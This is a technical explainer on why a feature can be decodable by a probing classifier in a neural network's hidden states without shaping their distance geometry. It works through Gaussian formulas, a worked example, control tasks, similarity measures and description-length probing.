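# Probing classifiers and distance-based evaluation: why information can be present in a neural representation without shaping its geometry

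## Two tests of a hidden state: training a classifier and measuring distances

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether it carries information about some feature of the input. Researchers can also look for the feature by measuring distances, because inputs that share it should lie close together if it shapes how the network arranges its inputs. The two tests can disagree when the activity carries information about the feature but the distances depend mostly on something else. For example, if an anxious customer asks about a loan, a probe may correctly detect the anxiety from the network's vector for that sentence, while the nearest vectors belong to other sentences about loans, some calm and some cheerful.

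In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in three chat models playing thirty characters with set emotions and areas of expertise. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe scored 0.97 at telling the characters apart, while a nearest-neighbour method scored 0.77 (chance is 0.5). The gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.09 when they gave the models single sentences labelled by sentiment.

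A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers into new ones. The list a network computes for an input at a given layer is a hidden state. Language models compute one for every token (a word or part of a word), and speech models compute one for every short frame of audio. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers, so a hidden state is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space with directions and distances. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers use the last token's hidden state or average the states of all tokens, and this choice can affect their results.

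### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal account of the method. In practice it runs as follows.

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run a set of labelled inputs through it and store the hidden state of each at one chosen layer.
3. Split the items into a training part and a held-out part. Related items have to stay on the same side: Sun and colleagues never divided a conversation between the two, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the conversation.
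4. Train the classifier on the training part. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the sums match the labels. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), can also combine coordinates in more complicated ways.
5. Score the classifier on the held-out part.

A probe's score may be its accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it on held-out data.

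Belinkov traces the idea to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for linear classifiers attached to image networks, and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, even though no layer can add information about the picture. They explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. Similarly, a linear probe measures how easy a feature is to read, not how much information is there.

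Between 2016 and 2019, researchers probed successive network layers for parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Belinkov's review collected the criticism that followed. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, because the network may not use a feature that a probe can decode.

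### Why a high score can mislead

Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the input. In the extreme case, the probe itself performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, shows how this can happen. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Non-linear probes did far better, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. But when researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 99%. A non-linear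 probe can work out a piece's colour by combining whose piece it is with whose turn it is, so its success with black and white was weak evidence about whether the network represents colour as such.

The second worry, which applies even to linear probes, is the number of dimensions. If there are no more points than dimensions, and the points are in general position (no accidental alignments), a flat boundary can separate them under every possible labelling. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) describes Thomas Cover's 1965 proof that nearly all labellings remain separable until there are about twice as many points as dimensions, after which the separable fraction drops towards zero. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, that limit is roughly 8,000 examples, and many probing datasets are smaller. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear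 classifier could fit the training labels without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer (six datasets, 28 layers). A perfect fit to the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the hidden states encode the property being probed.

### Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

Scoring the probe on held-out items removes much of this second worry, and researchers can check whether it has by shuffling the labels. They assign the labels at random, train the same probe and score it on held-out items. A score well above chance would suggest a leak between the training and held-out data. *To See or To Please* (2026) applies this check to 1,000 hidden states from each of three models that process images and text. With random labels, average accuracy was about 0.48, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. With the real labels, probes that separated states computed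 with the picture from states computed without it reached 0.99.

Shuffling misses one kind of memorisation, because the same word can turn up in both the training and the held-out sentences. A probe for parts of speech could simply remember that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model of the time:

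| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On accuracy alone the three probes look the same. The large MLP could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% says much less about ELMo.

Control tasks suit single words best, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. Later researchers have adapted the idea to check for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels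 among states at the same position, and probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random word tags must come from the probe alone. Hidden states contain the identity of the word, and some make it easier to read than others, so a control score depends on both the probe and the hidden state. The paper tests a method that reads out a property by prompting the language model. This method reached 74% on random tags and was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although a separate test had suggested the opposite.

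Probing untrained networks helps show what training contributed. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit classifier already cut probe error from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT, a widely studied language model, with probes on 100 copies with random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed reliably from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed reliably. Much of the information is already in the words and survives passing through random layers, so the comparison measures only what training added, not whether the features can be decoded.

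### Measuring distances

Distance tests don't need a trained probe. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) gives its range as −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to +1 (the same direction). Cosines between real hidden states often fall in only part of that range. Sun and colleagues took random pairs of states and found an average cosine of 0.62 in Qwen-3-8B but 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so a value of 0.6 is about average for Qwen-3-8B and high for Mistral-7B. Either measure is an ambient distance when it is computed over the full, untransformed space.

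One test built on these measures is the nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which labels a point by a vote among the *k* closest labelled points, often five or ten. It needs labels but has no weights to train.

The ABX test, common in speech research, works on triples. In an example from *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025), X and A are two recordings of "bag" and B is a recording of "beg". The test succeeds if X lies closer to A than to B. The score is the share of triples that succeed, with ties counting half, so chance is 50%. The experimenter can use the same speaker throughout, or take X from a different speaker than A and B to test whether X still lies closer to A despite the change of voice.

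To measure cluster agreement, a researcher groups nearby hidden states using an algorithm such as k-means, without using the labels, and then checks how well the groups match the labels. A common measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of similarities. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) took pairs of spoken utterances and correlated the cosine similarity of the network's vectors with the similarity of the phonetic transcriptions. For single frames of audio, the correlations were weak even where a probe could identify the speech sound. They suspected this was partly because they were correlating with a yes-or-no variable that is mostly "no", so a low RSA score does not always reflect a property of the hidden states.

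Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) alongside these tests. Without using labels, PCA finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the hidden states along the first two components shows roughly what contributes most to the distances between them.

Much everyday software relies on distance alone. Semantic search turns a query and a set of documents into vectors, usually called embeddings, and returns the closest documents. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) finds the topics of a text collection by grouping sentence embeddings that point in similar directions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses cosine similarity to pair each post from a simulated forum with the most similar real one, and values above 0.5 correspond to human judgements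 that two texts share a topic. Systems that search recordings for similar utterances work in much the same way. Distance is often good enough for matching topics, but it can fail badly when a small change reverses the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two words had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

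### Four possible outcomes

A probe, unlike a distance, learns from labels and can give each coordinate any weight, including zero. If mood occupies one direction among 4,096, a probe can ignore the others. In a distance, each direction's influence depends on how widely the points spread along it, so the directions with the widest spread largely determine which points are neighbours. A kNN vote or an ABX triple also uses labels, but they don't change the distances.

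Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, also concluded that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates that cosine similarity misses. They used the language model Electra to make two vectors for each sentence, one by averaging the tokens and one from a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet probes did about equally well with either on tasks in morphology, syntax and semantics. This is weaker evidence than it seems that information can be present without affecting distances, because two kinds of vector can point in unrelated directions while each kind still gives a sentence the same neighbours.

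A feature is prominent when it accounts for a large share of the mean squared distance between hidden states. A feature can be decodable, prominent, both or neither.

The difference between positive and negative emotion can be both detectable by a classifier and visible in the geometry. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), linear probes distinguished prompts with positive emotion from those with negative emotion. In models with more than 3,000 dimensions, the two sets also formed separate clusters in a PCA plot of the final layer.

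The characters in Sun and colleagues' dialogues were decodable but not prominent in the representation's geometry. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.80 and cosine kNN scored 0.57, which fell to 0.54 when the researchers kept only the ten leading principal components. Averaging can hide such a gap. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports one vector for each of 171 emotions, and neighbouring vectors represent related emotions. For example, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987. But each vector is an average, which cancels much of the topic variation that separates individual sentences, so the result does not show that one frightened sentence lies near another.

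Labels assigned by coin toss, like those in the shuffled-label check, are neither decodable nor prominent.

The remaining combination, prominent but not decodable, hardly occurs with enough training data. If a feature accounts for much of the distance, the average hidden states of its classes lie far apart, and a linear probe can use the direction between them. A distance test can still succeed where a linear probe fails. For example, four tight clusters might lie at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners sharing a label. Every point's nearest neighbours share its label, so kNN is nearly perfect, but no straight line separates the two labels. The averages for the two labels coincide at the centre of the square, so the label is not prominent in the sense used here, even though the clusters are. Lee and colleagues list real features with curved layouts, including days of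 the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral, where a label can depend on position along the curve without following any single direction.

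## Why a decodable feature can leave distances almost unchanged

A probe can succeed where a distance test fails even when the hidden states have no curved or otherwise complicated layout. This can happen with just two classes that each form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, a case in which both tests have exact formulas.

### Formulas for two Gaussian classes

Suppose half the sentences in a set are anxious and half are calm, and the hidden states of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The two clouds have the same shape but different centres. Let D be the mean difference, the vector from the calm centre to the anxious one, and let |D| be its length. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much states with the same label vary in each direction. Its trace, tr(S), is the sum of the variances of the coordinates.

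A linear probe with weights w gives a hidden state h the score wᵀh, a weighted sum of its coordinates. The anxious and calm scores form two bell curves whose centres lie wᵀD apart, each with standard deviation √(wᵀSw). The best probe maximises the gap between the centres relative to the standard deviation.

A change of coordinates finds it. Rescale the space so that each class has variance 1 in every direction. No direction is now noisier than another, so the best probe points straight from one centre to the other. Back in the original coordinates, its weights and the separation it achieves are

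w = S⁻¹D and z = √(DᵀS⁻¹D).

The direction S⁻¹D is Fisher's linear discriminant. The Fisher distance z is the number of within-class standard deviations between the two centres along that direction.

Accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures of a probe's performance, both follow from z. A threshold halfway between the centres classifies a share Φ(z/2) of the states correctly, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn anxious state scores higher than a randomly drawn calm one. The difference between their scores has mean z and standard deviation √2, so this probability is Φ(z/√2). Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) show in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that the AUROC formula holds when the probe's scores are Gaussian, even if the hidden states are not. The scores they measured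 in language models were largely Gaussian.

The squared distance between two independent states from the same class averages 2 tr(S), because each state contributes its own variance. For states from different classes, the difference D between the class means raises the average to 2 tr(S) + |D|². Half of all random pairs come from the same class and half from different classes, so the overall mean squared distance is 2 tr(S) + |D|²/2, of which the feature contributes |D|²/2.

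The total variance of the hidden states is tr(S) + |D|²/4, since each class centre lies |D|/2 from the overall mean. That is exactly half of the mean squared distance, and the feature's part, |D|²/4, is also exactly half. The feature therefore accounts for the same share of both:

share = (|D|²/4) / (tr(S) + |D|²/4).

This share determines how prominent a feature is. If the network adds a thousand coordinates of unrelated variation, tr(S) grows and the share falls, but z stays the same.

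### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates. In 999 of them, both classes have the same mean and a variance of 1. In the remaining coordinate, the class means differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each class is 0.25. The means in that coordinate are therefore four standard deviations apart, and the best linear probe classifies 97.7% of states correctly.

The feature barely changes the distances. The total within-class variance is 999 + 0.0625, which gives a mean squared distance of 1,998.1 within a class and 1,999.1 across classes. In an ABX test, X is on average closer to A than to B by 1 in squared distance, but random variation in the other coordinates gives this difference a standard deviation of about 109, so the test succeeds 50.4% of the time. With 2,000 labelled examples, the single nearest neighbour has the right label about 51% of the time. Cosine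 similarity, measured from the overall mean, also barely differs, averaging +0.00025 within a class and −0.00025 across classes.

Multiplying the one informative coordinate by 100 makes the gap between the means 100 and the standard deviation 25, so z is still 4.

| | Original | Informative coordinate × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe, accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Best linear probe, AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
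| Mean squared distance, same class | 1,998.1 | 3,248 |
| Mean squared distance, different classes | 1,999.1 | 13,248 |
| Feature's share of total variance | 0.025% | 61% |
| ABX score | 50.4% | about 95% |

The share of variance in the original example could be even smaller. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) considers k features, each with variance 1, alongside M unrelated coordinates, each with variance s². A linear probe recovers the features perfectly, yet their share of the variance is k/(k + s²M), which approaches zero as M grows.

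### Which changes each test survives

Stretching one coordinate is an invertible linear map, which multiplies every hidden state by a matrix A that has an inverse. Such a map does not change how well the best linear probe performs, because for any weights w on the old states, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same scores on the new ones. Mutual information, the number of bits that the hidden state reveals about the label, does not change even under non-linear invertible maps, because the old state can be computed from the new one. A linear probe may fail after a non-linear map, although the information is still there.

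Far fewer transformations preserve distances. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sort common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve Euclidean distance. The order of a point's neighbours also stays the same under uniform scaling, which multiplies every distance by the same factor. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarity, but a shift can change it because the angles are measured from the origin and a shift moves the points relative to the origin.

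Two networks can therefore hold the same information about a feature, in an equally readable form, yet differ considerably in which representations are close together. Yao and colleagues point out that this can happen in every transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention mechanism uses dot products between "query" and "key" vectors to determine which earlier tokens matter. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product, and so the network's outputs, unchanged, but it can change the distances between keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could then discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

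This argument does not apply to the hidden states that most probing studies use. Those states come from the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, which the change to queries and keys does not affect. One can also object that training produces one specific set of weights, and that its distances are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but ask researchers to check that the distances are stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

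The same distinction matters when comparing probes. Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and tested how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. They compared each probe's weights with those of a probe trained on the target dataset. Across models, layers and subjects, the ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in AUROC. A cosine that weights each direction by the variance of the target data explained at least 93%. Unlike the ordinary cosine, the weighted one stays the same under any invertible linear map of the representation.

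### What close neighbours do show

A distance test score reliably above chance is good evidence that the information is present, provided that related items are not split between the training and held-out data. If the hidden state carried no information about the label, a kNN vote on held-out data would be at chance, and X would be as likely to lie near B as near A. A linear probe may still fail even when the distance test succeeds, as in the earlier example of four clusters at the corners of a square.

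Prominence gives a stronger guarantee. The variance within a class along D is at least |D|²/z², since otherwise a probe along D would beat the best one. Putting this into the formula for the share gives

share ≤ z²/(4 + z²).

If a feature accounts for half of the variance, its Fisher distance is at least 2, which for Gaussian classes means an AUROC of at least 0.92. If it accounts for a tenth, the AUROC is at least 0.68. However, a large Fisher distance does not guarantee any minimum share of the variance. When the Fisher distance is z = 4, an invertible map can give the feature any share from almost nothing to almost 80%.

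In principle, enough data would fix the failure in the worked example, although the sample required is enormous. With unlimited examples, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest point makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. A kNN vote matches the best possible classifier if k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly.

Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, bound how quickly the kNN error falls. For n examples in d dimensions, one term of their bound is proportional to

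‖w‖ · (k/n)^(1/d),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector of a logistic probe, a linear probe that outputs probabilities. In 1,000 dimensions, halving this term by collecting data would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many examples. Real hidden states usually vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the practical position is better than that, and the bound is a guarantee rather than an estimate.

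The weight length is the more useful part. A feature that varies little needs a large weight to produce confident predictions, and a large weight means the label changes over a short distance. In the worked example, the best logistic probe has a weight of 16 on the informative coordinate before the stretch and 0.16 after it. Rimanic and colleagues tested the idea on six datasets, with 30 ways of turning images or text into vectors. On Yelp reviews, several of these methods had similar accuracy under logistic regression but noticeably different accuracy under kNN. When linear probes do about equally well on different sets of vectors, Rimanic and colleagues expect the vectors whose probes have smaller weights to do better with kNN.

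### Fisher's direction and the mean difference

A simpler probe uses the mean difference D as its weights, without adjusting for the within-class covariance S. In the worked example, D and S⁻¹D point the same way, so the two probes are equivalent. The directions differ when another source of variation is neither parallel nor perpendicular to D. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes this effect as a shear, which tilts the two clouds so that the line joining their centres is no longer perpendicular to the boundary between them.

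A two-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that anxiety moves the hidden state one unit to the right. Topic moves it along the upward diagonal with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else moves it perpendicular to that diagonal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean difference points right, so a probe along it measures the horizontal coordinate, which also depends on topic, and has an AUROC of 0.84. Fisher's direction points down and to the right, almost perpendicular to the topic diagonal, so topic barely affects a probe along it, and the AUROC is above 0.999.

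Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two directions by a continuous family,

w = (S + λI)⁻¹D,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that they vary. At λ = 0 the result is Fisher's direction. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and less, and w turns towards D. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives an AUROC of 0.93. The mean difference has a separate use in steering, where researchers add a vector to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour, and the best direction for that need not be the best probe.

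This family also includes ordinary probes, such as those fitted by ridge regression, which is a linear fit with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When ridge regression predicts a two-class label, its solution has the direction (S + λI)⁻¹D, where λ is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty therefore moves the probe's direction towards the mean difference.

### Similarity measures as averages over many probes

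A single feature can be decodable without affecting distances, but geometry and decoding are linked when one averages over many features. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) argue for this link in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They take two networks that process the same inputs and a target, meaning one number for each input, and fit the best linear readout of that target from each network. If the two sets of predictions agree for most targets, the networks make similar information available. Harvey and colleagues prove that several established measures of similarity between networks equal this agreement, averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

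The measures differ in how they penalise the readout. Let X be the table of hidden states, with one row for each input and the mean of each column subtracted, and let t be the target. The best readout maximises

wᵀXᵀt/M − ½ wᵀGw, with G = aC + bI,

where C is the total covariance of the hidden states. The number a sets the price of large predictions, and b sets the price of large weights. The solution is w = G⁻¹Xᵀt/M. When the target is a label with two equally common classes, Xᵀt/M is proportional to the mean difference, and the choice of a and b gives the directions from the previous section.

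| Penalty | Similarity measure | Readout of a two-class label |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs | Mean difference |
| a = 0, with b computed from C | ENSD, the effective number of shared dimensions | Mean difference |
| b = 0 | CCA (canonical correlation analysis), which finds the directions in the two networks that correlate best | Fisher's direction |
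| a = 1, b = λ | GULP, a distance between predictions | Ridge regression, between the two |

The formula weights each principal component's contribution to the predictions by v/(av + b), where v is the component's variance. CCA weights all components equally, however small their variance. CKA weights them in proportion to their variance, as squared distances do. Ridge regression gives nearly full weight to components with variance well above λ and almost none to those well below it.

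Averaging over targets can hide the loss of a single feature. In the worked example, replacing the informative coordinate with random noise of the same total variance reduces probe accuracy from 97.7% to 50%. Yet with enough inputs, the CKA between the original and altered states is 0.9999. In the stretched version, the same replacement gives a CKA of 0.0001. CCA is 0.999 in both cases because 999 of the 1,000 directions still match and CCA weights them equally. A high similarity score therefore does not show that two networks share any particular feature.

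Harvey and colleagues also relate decoding to shape. The Procrustes distance P is the difference that remains between two sets of hidden states after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Let E be the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions. With both sets scaled to the same total size,

P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R, which is at least 2, measures how many dimensions the difference between the networks is spread over. If P is close to zero, E must be too, so networks with nearly the same shape support nearly the same readouts. The reverse holds only when R is small. With P = 1 and R = 100, for instance, the shapes differ a great deal, but E lies between 0.01 and 0.03.

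We can infer little from the bound about a sentence's neighbours in one network, because the bound compares two networks and averages over targets. It also concerns distances between states that have been multiplied by G^(−1/2). With CKA's penalty, this multiplication only scales the states uniformly, so P describes the ordinary distances. With CCA's penalty, it whitens the states, giving every direction equal variance before any distance is measured. Whitening is also a possible remedy for misleading distances.

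### Penalties and small samples

Most probes in practice are trained with a penalty on their weights, so they lack the ideal probe's invariance. Yao and colleagues show that when the penalty is on squared weights, only transformations that preserve distance leave the fitting procedure unaffected. In the worked example, the informative coordinate needs a weight of 16 before the stretch and 0.16 after it, so the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times higher before the stretch. A penalised probe therefore relies more on high-variance features, as distances do, but it can still use the labels to ignore directions that do not help.

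A penalty often helps because the probe has to estimate both D and S from examples. With 2,000 training examples for the 1,000 coordinates, an unpenalised Fisher probe would reach about 91% accuracy, by a standard approximation, with or without the stretch. It falls short of 97.7% because its estimates of D and S are noisy.

A very strong penalty makes the probe use the estimated mean difference instead. This estimate has a small error in each of the 999 uninformative coordinates, and together the errors have a length of about 1.4. The true mean difference has a length of only 1, so accuracy is 64%. The stretch increases that length to 100, which makes the errors negligible, and accuracy returns to 97.7%. On these 2,000 examples, the strongly penalised probe is less accurate than the unpenalised one on the original states and more accurate on the stretched ones.

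Sadeghi and Becker measured which λ gives the best compromise in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For both truthfulness and sentiment, held-out AUROC peaked when λ was about 0.3 to 3 times the average within-class variance per coordinate. The best probe they found therefore lay between the mean difference and the least penalised probe. The average variance was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same λ would be a severe penalty in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma.

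A probe with an unsuitable penalty can make a feature look absent. Kutluozen and colleagues probed an untrained image network for the positions of objects in drawn scenes. With a fixed ridge penalty, the probe explained 33% of the variance in position. It explained 66% when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on data held out from the fit. The fixed penalty had affected the untrained network more because its states varied less. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one, or one layer with another, therefore requires choosing the penalty separately for each.

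Removing the penalty does not restore the ideal probe when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The estimate of S then has no inverse, because the training examples do not vary in some directions. Many boundaries can usually separate such a training set perfectly. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, a logistic probe tends to the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The margin is a Euclidean distance, so stretching one coordinate can change which boundary has the widest margin. In probing studies, probes often fit their training labels perfectly, so many that researchers describe as unpenalised still depend on the scale of the features.

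### Counting the effort a probe needs

Accuracy on a large training set does not measure how hard the feature was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this difficulty. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

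Voita and Titov compute this code length in two ways. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, the first of them uncompressed. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A probe that learns from few examples encodes the early blocks in fewer bits. In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe itself, described by a probability distribution over its weights. The code gets longer the further that distribution is from one that both sides agreed on beforehand.

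They tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which each word has a fixed random tag. Each table cell gives the result for real parts of speech, followed by the result for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words, no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
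| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. It kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but the code-length ranking did not. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second part-of-speech experiment, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random weights.

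Description-length probes are still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out both codes for its probes. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn a feature, which is different from how much the feature affects distances. Mutual information limits how many bits any code can save, and stretching a coordinate does not change that limit. In the worked example, an online code built on a probe with no preference for small weights would be equally long before and after the stretch. With a penalised probe, the code would be shorter after the stretch because the probe would need fewer examples to find the feature. A short code is therefore evidence of prominence only to the extent that the probe favours high-variance directions.

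### What the algebra leaves open

The formulas allow a decodable feature to account for almost any share of the variance below its upper limit, but they do not predict the share in a real network. Penalties tend to favour large features, which may affect the share because a network's last layer is itself a linear readout. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this by training a small network to output two coordinates, once with weight decay (a penalty on all of the network's weights) and once without. Linear probes recovered the coordinates perfectly from both versions, but the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance of the hidden states with weight decay and 78% without it. Probes did equally well on an untrained network of the same size, where the coordinates accounted for only about 20% of the variance.

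In large pretrained networks the share was much lower. In the base version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the hidden states. The positions consist of twelve numbers, which could not have explained all of that variance, since in one of the two drawing styles even the top twelve principal components together explained only 61%. Positions were easier to decode in the largest DINOv3 model tested than in the smallest, but they explained less of the variance in the hidden states. The variance explained by the probes rose from 85.5% to 91.4%, while the share explained by the positions fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

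The share of variance that a decodable feature explains also depends on the network's architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on small networks that learned to predict the next step of a random walk on a grid. Three numbers describing the walker's position and the elapsed time explained between 86% and 99% of the variance in a transformer's hidden states just after its first attention step. Recurrent networks, which read the walk one step at a time, predicted it equally well, and probes could decode the same three numbers from them, but those numbers explained only part of the variance in their hidden states. Features can also explain very different shares of the variance within a single network. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network in which an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and a harder one only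 about 5%, although the network had learned to output both.

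## Networks trained on features of known difficulty

A feature's share of the variance is hard to interpret in a pretrained network, because nobody knows in advance which features the network computes. A feature might have a small share because the network doesn't use it. Researchers can rule this out by training small networks to output features they choose, then measuring how much of the hidden states' variance each feature explains.

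### Features that compete for one label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained image networks to classify them by colour, shape or texture. Linear probes could decode all three properties from the upper layers of untrained networks, colour best and texture worst. Training on one property made it easier to decode and the other two harder, although probes still decoded those two better than chance. When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, one always became much more decodable than the other. Colour became more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, which matches the order in the untrained networks.

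In a second experiment, the inputs were 32-bit strings. Half of each string held an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the bits could compute. The other half held a hard feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones.

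When a hard feature loses this competition, a probe cannot decode it and it has little effect on distances, so the experiment does not produce a gap between the two measures. Producing the gap requires giving each feature its own output, so that the network has to compute both.

### One easy output and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) based a full study on this design in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their basic network is an MLP with four hidden layers and two outputs. Its input is a string of random bits (32 in the main text, 64 in the appendix). The easy output copies one input bit, and the hard output is the parity of four others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. In most runs the easy bit was repeated in four input positions so that both features depended on the same number of inputs. With a single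 copy, the results were similar but the gap between the features was slightly smaller.

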